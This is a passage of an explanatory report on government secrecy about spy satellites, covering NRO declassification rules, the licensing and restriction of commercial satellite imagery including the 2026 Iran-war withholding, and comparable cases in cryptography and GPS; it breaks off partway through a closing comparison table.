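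Better commercial cameras don't reveal which places the government chose to photograph, how often it looked, or what its analysts concluded. A company could photograph every airfield in Russia each morning without learning which one worried the CIA. Amateurs such as Langbroek can use a large satellite's orbit to work out when it will pass over a place, but they can't tell whether its operators will point the camera there.

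### What the NRO's rules protect, and for how long

The *National Reconnaissance Office Review and Redaction Guide* (2017) sets out what NRO reviewers may release from records at least 25 years old. The agency released this 2015 edition, with cuts, in 2017. Its cover gives a declassification date of 31 December 2063. Under the main rules on satellites, reviewers treat the first KH-11 very differently from CORONA or HEXAGON.

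| Subject | What reviewers could release | What they had to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| First KH-11 | Designation, first launch date, use of electronic light sensors and a relay satellite | Nearly everything else |
| Best resolution of any imaging satellite | "Better than" 2 feet (0.6 m) | The actual figure, apart from one failed experiment in 1963 |
| Speed | Pictures arrive in near-real time | Exact response times |
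| Targets | For declassified systems, totals by broad region | How officials chose them, and what they asked current satellites to photograph |
| Signals satellites | Their existence, general types of orbit, limited facts about three early programmes | Which signals they collected, designs, costs and weaknesses |
| Current and future imaging satellites | Nothing | Everything |

In 2012 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel allowed the NRO to keep information about its space systems classified for 50 years instead of the usual 25. Staff who write a classified document about a particular satellite therefore mark it for release after 50 years. At that point, reviewers can extend the secrecy until the document is 75 years old, and a further extension is possible after that.

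The 50-year exemptions cover more than current technology. Reviewers must also withhold information that reveals ground stations in use, security procedures still in effect, or covert relationships from some defunct satellite programmes. They must withhold most information about any programme that the classification guides still protect, but they then have to look into declassifying the whole programme and explain to the appeals panel why any of it should stay secret. Officials therefore have to justify the secrecy again under the guide, but they work for the agency that wants to keep it.

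Clinton's 1995 order limited the release of pictures to those from obsolete systems, and the NRO's guide excludes any system "of continued relevance to current or planned" ones, so age alone does not make a satellite obsolete. This helps explain why HEXAGON was declassified and the KH-11 was not. HEXAGON was the last of the film satellites used to search large areas, so its camera revealed little about what the NRO would fly next. A drawing of the 1976 KH-11 might still help an engineer understand its descendants, and each new launch in the series gives officials another reason to keep the first one secret.

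The government has more freedom to withhold satellite intercepts than satellite pictures. The 1995 executive order requires officials to review old pictures periodically for release, but no executive order requires this for old intercepts. Officials also have some discretion over pictures. According to FAS, the Director of National Intelligence must approve the release of an original satellite image, but the NGA's director can declassify reports and other products made from it.

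In a 2017 report to the Director of National Intelligence, the NRO said its reviewers asked not only "can we protect this?" but also "do we really need to protect this?" If they could not explain how a release would do harm, they would consider releasing the information. Aftergood (2017) writes in *NRO* that this policy was limited, since the agency did not look for new things to declassify and excluded every programme still in operation from review. The NRO also objected that nobody had told it how to decide when the public's interest in a secret outweighed the need to keep it. Aftergood did not expect agencies to overrule themselves on that point and suggested giving the decision to the appeals panel.

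An agency can leave the second question unasked until somebody appeals. In September 2017 John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, requested a 92-page NRO document from 2012 on what the agency's satellites could do, and the NRO refused to release any of it. *NRO GEOINT Capabilities, February 2012* (Greenewald, 2018) recounts that he appealed, arguing that the cover or the table of contents could hardly all be secret. The following March the NRO sent him the document with most of the text blacked out, so some parts had not needed protection.

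### Buying the ordinary pictures

While the NRO kept its best satellites secret, it became a major customer of the companies that sold less detailed pictures. In May 2022 it awarded Electro-Optical Commercial Layer (EOCL) contracts to three American firms, Maxar, BlackSky and Planet. The contracts ran for five years and could be extended year by year to ten. The NRO called the awards a "historic expansion" of its commercial buying, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Awards Imagery Contracts to Maxar, BlackSky, and Planet Worth Billions*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the agency planned to spend more than $4 billion over the decade. Maxar held the largest share.

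The companies were soon sending the government 50,000 raw images a week, and analysts used about 10,000 of them, according to Defense Daily's *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week*. So the government was using commercial images in bulk for everyday work. Major General Christopher Povak, the NRO's deputy director, said in December 2025 that this left the classified satellites free for missions only the military needed. Commercial images were also easier to share with allies.

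Commercial images can also help protect the secret ones. Cardillo recalled that when officials wanted to publish something they had seen in a classified image, he would often suggest releasing a less detailed commercial picture instead. The public got the information, and the NRO revealed nothing about its cameras. This resembles the 1967 proposal to admit to taking coarse pictures in order to hide the sharp ones, except that officials no longer have to admit to anything.

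In 2025, NRO officials warned the companies to expect a cut of up to 30 per cent in EOCL spending for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Breaking Defense's *US cuts to commercial space imagery could endanger long-term health of industry* (2025). Defense Daily's *Commercial Imagery May See $300 Million-$400 Million Cut in NRO Budget* reported a larger possible cut, of $300 million to $400 million from a total of $1 billion for commercial imagery, which apparently included radar pictures. Outsiders could not check either figure because the NRO's budget is classified.

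Scolese would neither confirm nor deny the cut when a congressman asked him in May. A congressional staffer told Defense One (2025) that the cut could be "catastrophic" for Maxar if the NRO spread it evenly, because the firm depended heavily on the agency. In June six companies protested in a letter to Congress, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts* (2025). They complained that the request also removed all funding for a programme to buy commercial radar images. BlackSky's third-quarter revenue of $19.6 million fell short of analysts' expectations. Its executives said that foreign customers might soon be its largest source of revenue, according to ISS Tracker's *BlackSky hit by U.S. budget cuts, but international demand lifts outlook*.

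Congress moved to restore the money. The NRO has also kept expanding the range of data it buys. In May 2026 the NRO (2026) announced contracts with EarthDaily, ICEYE and Pixxel, covering ordinary pictures, radio signals and images that record many narrow bands of colour. In August it announced another programme to buy commercial images made with radar, which can see at night and through cloud, and said the programme built on its experience with EOCL.

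Meanwhile, the government kept building its own satellites. *NRO Successfully Launches NROL-95 Mission Through National Security Space Launch Program* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the NRO has launched hundreds in recent years, many of them for a new constellation of smaller spacecraft. The NRO still keeps their capabilities secret. If companies match the KH-11, the NRO will probably have something newer to keep secret.

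### A real lead, or a habit?

The main argument for the remaining secrecy is the gap in resolution. If the outside estimates are right, the NRO's best pictures are about three times as sharp as commercial ones, and foreign governments cannot be sure which details they need to hide. The leaks have not removed that advantage. The manual Kampiles sold described the satellite of 1978, and later versions may differ from it in ways Moscow does not know. Trump's picture showed what one camera could do from one angle on one afternoon, which helps an adversary much less than a specification would.

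Some of the secrecy is harder to defend on these grounds. In 2015 reviewers could say only that the best resolution of an American satellite was "better than" 2 feet, though companies began selling pictures at about 1 foot that year. Officials protected the name KENNEN long after it had appeared in a book, though an adversary can't learn anything about a camera from a name. They also spent three years deciding how much of a picture to release when anyone could already see it online. In each case someone may have feared that one confirmation would lead to the next, as Helms did in the 1970s, but the releases of the past thirty years give little support to that fear.

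The secrecy of the pictures from the first KH-11 satellites is the hardest to judge. The pictures are nearly fifty years old, and most of the places they show have changed. Commercial cameras may have matched some of them, but nobody outside government can tell, because the NRO has never published their resolution. Protecting the engineering is a better reason to keep the spacecraft secret than the photographs, since the agencies could blur the photographs, as they did for environmental scientists in the 1990s. Blurring would not help if officials objected to revealing the targets.

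The NRO will soon have to decide whether to keep at least some of this secret. Under the 2015 guide, a document written in 1976 is declassified on 31 December 2026 unless reviewers have exempted it again, in which case it can stay classified until 2051.

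## How did Washington license private imaging satellites and still control their pictures?

American companies that photograph the Earth from orbit, including those that sell the NRO its routine pictures, must hold a federal licence. The licence lets officials limit how sharp the pictures are, where the company points the camera and when customers see the results. Officials have also kept pictures from the public by buying them first and, in 2026, by asking for them to be withheld.

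### Why officials allowed sharp private cameras

President George H. W. Bush signed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act on 28 October 1992, about six weeks after the Pentagon acknowledged the NRO. A 1984 law had already allowed the Commerce Department to license private imaging satellites, but no company had launched one. The 1984 law required operators to sell their raw pictures to every customer on the same terms. The 1992 act dropped this rule for privately funded satellites, so a company could now sell a picture exclusively to one customer.

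The main argument for the change was foreign competition. France and Russia were already selling pictures from space, while American firms that had built far better cameras for the NRO could sell them only to the government, whose defence budget was shrinking. If Washington kept those firms out of the market, customers would buy French and Russian pictures, which American officials could not control.

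In January 1993 the department licensed WorldView Imaging, a Californian start-up, to build a satellite with a resolution of 3 metres. Lockheed's plan was harder to approve because it wanted to sell pictures at about 1 metre, sharper than anything on the market. President Clinton settled the policy in March 1994 with Presidential Decision Directive 23. According to the White House's summary, the government would look favourably on satellites whose performance was already available, or planned, on the world market. Lockheed got its licence the next month, and its satellite became IKONOS.

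In April 1994, the government agreed that a company could sell 1-metre pictures while it still kept CORONA's coarser ones secret. The officials who compared CORONA's technology with the commercial market may have had the new American satellites in mind. If so, they were describing a market that the government was just then permitting.

### What a licence required

The 1992 act required a company to operate its satellite in a way that preserved national security and respected the international obligations of the United States. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about the satellite's orbit and the company's agreements with foreign partners. It also had to offer other governments the pictures it took of their own territory, on reasonable terms. Directive 23 also required companies to keep a record of what customers asked them to photograph and to let the government inspect it.

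The most important condition became known as shutter control, the government's power to order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of an area. Under the directive, the Secretary of Defense could decide that pictures threatened national security, and the Secretary of State could decide that they threatened foreign policy or a treaty obligation. The Secretary of Commerce then decided whether to impose the limit, and disagreements among the secretaries could go to the president. The government could also require a company to encrypt its transmissions with approved equipment, so that officials could keep receiving pictures when other customers could not.

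*Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains why this arrangement was useful to the government. Barring a newspaper from printing a photograph would almost certainly conflict with the First Amendment, but an order to a satellite company is much harder to challenge in court because it stops the picture before any newspaper has it.

The government has never formally used shutter control, but a company can still take it into account. ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, notes that licensed companies set their own restrictions to avoid sanctions. Officials seldom need to give an order if the companies restrain themselves.

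### How sharp, and of where

Officials also used licences to limit how much detail a company could sell. In December 2000, Space Imaging, which ran IKONOS, got permission for a half-metre satellite on condition that it hold back its sharpest pictures for 24 hours. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could record details as small as 0.41 metres, but its owner had to blur the pictures to 0.5 metres for ordinary customers. The Commerce Department relaxed that limit in 2014, after the American operator DigitalGlobe argued that it needed to compete with foreign rivals. The change made possible the 0.3-metre pictures of 2015.

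The government therefore partly determined when companies caught up with the old secret cameras. Officials decided how good American commercial pictures could be, and sometimes delayed better ones for years. People who argue that private capability made secrecy pointless usually overlook this and treat that capability as if it had developed independently of the government.

Congress imposed a stricter limit on pictures of Israel. Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman added a clause to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997, which became law in September 1996. It barred agencies from licensing American companies to sell pictures of Israel more detailed than those on sale elsewhere. The Commerce Department set the limit at 2 metres. In practice the limit also applied to the Palestinian territories, and for years Gaza looked noticeably blurred on Google Earth. The same clause kept pictures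 of Israel out of the KH-7 release.

France's Pléiades satellites were producing pictures sold at half a metre by 2012, yet the American limit for pictures of Israel stayed at 2 metres for another eight years. The department changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020, after finding that comparable foreign pictures were "readily and consistently available", according to New Space Economy (2026), a trade website. Officials were slow to change the limit even though the law explicitly tied it to what outsiders could do. The new limit only roughly matched the resolution foreign companies had reached, so American firms still could not sell their best pictures of Israel.

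### Buying the pictures first

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. The Pentagon could have invoked shutter control, but its mapping agency, NIMA, instead paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million for a month's exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the area and extended the deal into December. Critics called this "chequebook shutter control".

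The purchase had several advantages over an order. Nobody had to declare that the pictures threatened national security, and news organisations had no order to challenge. Space Imaging made money, and the military received pictures it could share with allies more easily than secret ones. The 1992 act allowed exclusive sales, and the deal was affordable because there was only one satellite's pictures to buy. QuickBird, a competitor with sharper pictures, did not reach orbit until eleven days after the bombing started.

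In 2003 President George W. Bush replaced Directive 23 with a policy that told agencies to rely on commercial pictures as far as was practical. The government then helped to pay for new satellites, including WorldView-1 and GeoEye-1, by promising to buy their pictures. The suppliers were outside the classified world, but the government could regulate them and, in a crisis, restrict them. In 1986 the sharpest pictures on general sale had come from France's SPOT, which Washington could not regulate or restrict. France did stop SPOT from selling pictures of the Gulf to outsiders after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but that was a French decision. As the private industry grew, the public could see more, and because the best pictures now came from companies subject to American law, Washington also had more control for a time over what the public saw.

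The NGA, NIMA's successor, ran a system that let allies view unclassified commercial pictures the US government had paid for, mostly from the company then called Maxar. When President Trump paused American intelligence and aid to Ukraine in March 2025, the agency suspended Ukraine's access to the system for several days. Ukraine could still buy images directly from companies, but it had lost a large free supply. CJR reports that Maxar, since renamed Vantor, then saw more interest from foreign governments in building their own satellite systems.

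### Rules that follow the foreign market

By 2020 the Commerce Department accepted that it could not usefully stop Americans from selling imagery that foreigners also sold. Its new licensing rules, which took effect that July, classified satellites by what comparable imagery was already on the market.

| Tier | Who else sells similar data | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers that need no American licence, mainly foreign ones | Basic conditions only, with no shutter control |
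| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Basic conditions and shutter control |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus temporary extra limits, normally for no more than three years |

The rules come close to making the popular account law, because once foreign companies can match an American satellite, the government can no longer order its owner to stop taking pictures. Even a company with no rivals could expect its extra restrictions to expire. According to CJR, officials also promised to apply any shutter order to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

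In the summer of 2023, three years after the rules took effect, the Commerce Department removed 39 temporary conditions from existing licences. Several had applied to radar satellites. Umbra, a Californian company, immediately began offering radar pictures at a resolution of 16 centimetres, when its limit had been 25.

But the new rules limited only what officials could order through a licence. Companies could still withhold pictures on their own initiative or at someone's request, and they had begun to do so in other conflicts. In November 2023 Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* reported that several suppliers had limited their pictures of Gaza after *The New York Times* used such images to show where Israeli tanks were. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory that might help Russia.

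### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired back at American bases around the Gulf. In the first days, journalists relied heavily on Planet Labs, a Californian company whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Other news organisations used satellite pictures to show that the United States had probably carried out the strike that killed 175 people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

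Planet then restricted its pictures in three steps.

| Announced in 2026 | Area | Restriction | Who decided, according to Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | New pictures held for four days | Planet did not say whether officials had asked |
| 10–11 March | The same, plus Iran and nearby allied bases | Held for two weeks | Planet, after consulting experts inside and outside government |
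| 4 April | The same | Withheld indefinitely, including pictures taken since 9 March | Planet, at the government's request |

The first step left out Iran, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, so it mainly hid the damage Iranian weapons were doing to American bases and allies. After the second, a Planet spokesperson said the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Less than four weeks later, Planet told customers that the U.S. government had asked all suppliers of satellite images to withhold them "voluntarily". Planet expected to keep doing so until the war ended, but it would release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest.

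Planet would not say exactly how large an area it had restricted. Murphy, in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, looked through the BBC's account and found that the restriction seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Gohd (2026) reports in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, believed no company had ever restricted images of such a large region.

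Vantor, by contrast, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. It had long reserved the right to decide who could order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating or where an enemy was attacking. CBS News notes that Vantor had restricted pictures of American bases for years. In March the company promised not to delay the pictures of Iran that it gave to journalists. It had never given them pictures of allied forces, but it did release some pictures of damage inside Iran.

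Planet said the government had asked every supplier, but Vantor said nobody had contacted it. Planet may have worded its email loosely, or officials may have thought Vantor's existing policy already did what they wanted. The Pentagon declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell why the accounts differ.

Officials also did not explain why they made a request when the licences allowed them to give an order. An order would have needed a formal finding by a cabinet secretary, and under the 2020 rules it should have covered a small area for a short time. It could not have applied to any satellite in the lowest tier. A request could cover most of the Middle East for months and left no legal decision for a newspaper to contest. In this case all of these differences favoured a request, though they may not have been why officials chose one.

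Both companies also had commercial reasons to agree. Some operators earn as much as 59 per cent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Rudich (2026) in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*. Planet's defence and intelligence business was its fastest-growing, and had expanded by more than half in a year. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who co-founded Common Space, a non-profit that wants to fly its own satellite, told Murphy that "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin" when a company's largest customer also regulates it.

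The same investigation found gaps in places far from the fighting, including Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. Intelligence officials confirmed that they gave companies guidance about sensitive areas.

### How the pictures came back

Planet restored access to its Middle East pictures gradually. It was already doing so according to the headline of SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), published on 5 July. But the war intensified again that month, and on 11 November the researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in *The New York Times* that Planet had restored access only in part. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their article, adds that high-resolution pictures from several American suppliers had been restricted for much of the year.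 Some recent pictures were clearly getting out, since Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), a news report on the same article, carried a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

By then the restrictions had lasted far longer than the exclusive deal of 2001. They had also spread to Gaza and southern Lebanon, where, as Abdel-Ghani points out, the United States had not officially stationed troops.

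### Did foreign suppliers fill the gap?

Journalists found substitutes for some of the pictures they could no longer get. They bought high-resolution pictures from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and from websites in Australia, South Korea and Germany that resell images from many satellites. They also used free but much less detailed pictures from the European Union's Copernicus satellites. These were good enough for *The New York Times* to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and for Reuters to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island.

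*The Washington Post* turned to satellite images that Iran had published of what it described as more than a hundred successful strikes. Reporters compared them with the last available Planet pictures and the coarser European ones, and concluded that they appeared genuine. They also found ten damaged structures in older Planet pictures that the Iranian images had not shown. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged.

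These substitutes were slower and less detailed. Christoph Koettl, a visual investigator at *The New York Times*, told Murphy that in some of the free pictures he could not tell one kind of vehicle from another. Planet had also photographed almost everywhere daily, so journalists could look for events that nobody had reported. With Airbus, they usually had to know where to look before they paid. The tool Ballinger built in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza could still use European data, but without sharp American pictures, investigators struggled to identify what kind of building had been destroyed, or by which weapon.

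Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Commerce Department's space office, said that after the American firms stopped supplying pictures, competitors including Chinese ones soon offered images of the same places. MizarVision, a Chinese company, published pictures of American military activity during the war. In *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance* (Jassem, 2026), industry analyst Adrian Norris said China could now photograph any point on Earth several times a day at high resolution. He thought the NRO still had a dominant lead in military satellites, but that within five years no country would control commercial satellite imagery.

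Washington could not restrict Chinese companies through licences, so in May it imposed sanctions on three that it accused of supplying satellite pictures to Iran. The State Department also reportedly warned allies, in a leaked memo, against relying on Chinese satellite services.

Washington also asked for help from Europe, whose suppliers had been one of the main ways round the American restrictions. On 13 July the Council of the European Union agreed to delay Copernicus pictures of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images of Iran War* (2026) explains that the area included shipping lanes near the Strait of Hormuz. The area was small, and Geoawesome's *Open Earth Observation Just Became Conditional* stresses that users could still get every picture a day late. But a ship can travel hundreds of kilometres in a day,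 so the delay removed much of the pictures' value for anyone tracking ships.

### Whom did the limits protect?

The security argument for some restriction is strong. Todd Harrison, a former Air Force officer at the American Enterprise Institute, told Murphy that Iran had few surveillance satellites and depended on Russia, China and whatever it could buy. He thought American and European commercial pictures would help it choose targets and see whether its strikes had worked. Planet's customers normally get pictures within hours, soon enough to show where aircraft are parked. A company that sells to thousands of people cannot easily know whether one of them is passing pictures on.

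That argument supports a delay better than an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center in California, accepted that an enemy should not be able to use commercial pictures for targeting, but thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent that. He guessed that officials were more worried about embarrassment. His argument is convincing for aircraft and ships, which will have moved, but weaker for fixed targets. If Iran had hit a radar station, it could still use a two-week-old picture to decide whether to attack again.

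Iran, however, published its own satellite pictures of the damage, and several news organisations reported that it was also receiving images from China and targeting data from Russia. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, though some officials and members of Congress suspected it. The American restrictions may still have made Iran's work slower or more expensive, but they probably hindered Iran less than they hindered people who had no friendly government to supply them.

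The losses to those people were easier to identify. Open-source conflict investigator Benjamin Strick said the hold removed independent evidence in the first one to three days after a strike, when governments are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that even the earlier two-week delay made it harder to establish facts as events developed. Oxfam had used satellite pictures to check whether water systems in Gaza still worked before deciding what equipment to send. Amir Farhand, who runs a website that resells images, reported a "massive spike" in fake satellite pictures, which are harder to disprove when nobody can buy a real one.

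Harrison expects governments to make more requests like the one to Planet, but expects those requests to become less effective as more countries launch satellites. Greer's group hopes to put its satellite under non-U.S. law and avoid depending on government funding. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. Under such a plan, officials could write restrictions into the companies' contracts, and the companies might find these hard to refuse, even where the 2020 rules no longer let officials impose them through a licence.

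## Have other government secrets ended because outsiders caught up?

Cases other than satellites could also serve as precedents. In the 1970s academics rediscovered public-key cryptography, which Britain had invented in secret. Around 1990 other researchers published a code-breaking method that IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about since the 1970s. In the 1990s companies and civilian agencies found a way to correct the errors that the American government deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. The errors were a restriction on quality and never a secret, but the case can still show how a government responds when outsiders overcome its controls.

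### Public-key cryptography

Traditionally, before two people could exchange secret messages, one had to send the other a key by a safe route. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient makes two keys, publishes the one that locks messages and keeps secret the one that unlocks them. This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if they are large enough, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the primes from the result.

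James Ellis worked for CESG, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, that protected the government's own communications. As he recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, the armed forces of the 1960s struggled to manage vast quantities of encryption keys, but nobody looked for an alternative because everyone assumed there was none. Then he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a scheme in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. Ellis realised that two people might not need to share a key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this could work in principle, but he didn't know enough number theory to make it practical.

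His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover the message. Malcolm Williamson described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) and later found a way for two people to create a shared key by exchanging numbers that anyone could overhear.

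Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at an American conference in June 1976, and in November they published the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described what became known as RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's method. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the basic idea and a little over three on the practical method. Williamson wrote up his key exchange only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. By October 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle had presented a scheme that nobody at GCHQ had thought of, although it turned out to be weak.

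GCHQ said nothing about its own work for another twenty years. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, shortly after he retired. He explained that agencies normally revealed such secrets only for historical accuracy, once it was clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy", and he thought that time had come. GCHQ gave the paper a low classification and kept it internal.

The agency finally published it in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann copied CESG's explanation into a mailing-list message, *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). CESG said there had been "no urgency" to publish, but faster computers had made public-key methods practical. In 1994 it had also become responsible for protecting communications across the whole British government, which made it more visible and created a desire for openness. The immediate prompt was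 a conference paper by Cocks on a related problem. Cocks later told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust that people at his talk would inevitably have asked whether he had worked on early versions of the technique (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*).

CESG did not claim that publication in 1987 would have done any harm. Outsiders had made the technique public in 1976, so the agency was mainly hiding that it had got there first. It had also gained little from its lead. Cocks said that in the 1970s the method would have needed special hardware and been very slow, although its purpose was to save money. In 2016 GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, published facsimiles of Ellis's two papers from 1970, remarking that 46 years seemed a long enough wait. In the same speech, *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), he admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share with academia".

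### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in about 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and it became an American national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasoning behind it. Many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in its eight "S-boxes", tables that replace each group of six bits with a group of four.

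The designers had chosen the S-box tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that nobody outside had described. An attacker can't follow a single message far through DES, because the cipher mixes in the secret key in each of sixteen rounds. In this attack, the attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to an S-box. If a certain input difference often produces a certain output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will probably change from round to round. Pairs that match the prediction reveal parts of the key.

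IBM's team knew about this by 1974 and called it the "T attack", according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) by Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES. The team required that, at each S-box, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a given difference produce the same difference in the output, so an attacker's prediction would be right at most about a quarter of the time. The team also connected the rounds so that a prediction would have to be right at many S-boxes in succession, which made it very unlikely to hold through all sixteen rounds.

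IBM talked to the NSA and decided not to publish the design rules, because they would have given away the attack. Coppersmith said that the attack worked against many other ciphers, and that revealing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

Outsiders took about sixteen years to publish the method. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988. The next year, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. He and Eli Biham set out the full technique in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. They later extended the attack to all sixteen rounds, but it required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion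 messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press. He published the design rules in May 1994 to show that IBM had kept them quiet because of the cipher's hidden strengths, and that there was no trap door. His article appeared in IBM's journal with a note that the opinions were his and not necessarily the company's, so it was less formal than GCHQ's admission or a declassification order.

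After Biham and Shamir published the attack, silence could no longer keep it from other countries, but it still left people suspicious of DES. Coppersmith therefore had a good reason to speak, and he did so about four years later. GCHQ's staff had less to gain from an early admission, since their silence left nobody suspicious of RSA.

### Deliberate errors in GPS

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. From 25 March 1990 the Pentagon made the civilian signals less accurate by varying the satellites' clocks and altering the orbital data they sent. This feature, called selective availability, caused errors of up to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors, but there were not enough of them for the Gulf War, so the government relaxed the restriction in September 1990 and restored it in July 1991.

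Civilians could remove most of the errors too. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error in the position or distances that GPS gives, then broadcast a correction for nearby receivers to apply. This method, called differential GPS, also corrects some natural errors, so a civilian could get a more accurate position than a soldier using the military signal alone.

By 1995 commercial and government networks that corrected GPS signals were routinely providing positions accurate to about a metre in the United States and most of the world's populated areas, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The US Coast Guard was building one of these networks and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning another. Civilian agencies were therefore spending public money to remove errors that the Pentagon was adding to the signals.

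The Pentagon still thought the errors were useful because an enemy would find it easier to use the uncorrected civilian signal than to set up a correction station, and American forces could jam or destroy any station they found. The council's committee replied that anyone who could build a GPS-guided weapon could manage a correction station. The equipment was small, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in bursts that were hard to detect. The committee called selective availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and recommended setting the errors to zero at once. A study for the White House by Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), also titled *The Global Positioning System*, reached a less urgent conclusion. It described the threat from hostile use of GPS as minor for the time being and advised the Pentagon to develop ways of denying the signals in a specific war zone.

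In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals by 2006, and on 1 May 2000 he announced that they would stop that night. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he cited the benefits to civilian users and a finding that the change would have "minimal impact on national security". He added that the military had shown it could block GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world.

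Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible, said at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that he had asked the military in December 1998 to plan for turning off selective availability. It recommended going ahead in February 2000, just after the final test of regional denial succeeded. Money said this ability was the only thing holding up the decision. Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) collected other theories, including a wish to undercut a European rival to GPS and to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. Money denied that an international radio conference the following week was a motive, though he thought the news would be welcome there.

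Outsiders' success played some part. The government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* lists the spread of differential GPS as "another factor" in the decision to end Selective Availability, after the plan for regional denial. The correction networks had probably persuaded officials that the deliberate errors were not worth keeping for long, while the tests of regional denial determined when the government could remove them. Jamming was also more effective than the errors, because it stopped an enemy from using GPS even with corrections.

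The government could still have switched the GPS errors back on, using a feature called selective availability. In 2007 James Schlesinger, who as Secretary of Defense in 1974 had opposed admitting that spy satellites existed, chaired an advisory board on GPS. He told the board he could not conceive of any situation in which selective availability would still be credible, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September the government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature.

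### The delays compared

Each lag in the table runs from when the state had the capability, or imposed the restriction, to when outsiders matched or defeated it. The GPS lag is an upper limit because differential GPS was already widespread by 1995.

| Case | State had it | Outsiders matched it | Lag | Official admission or change | Further delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 | 21 years |
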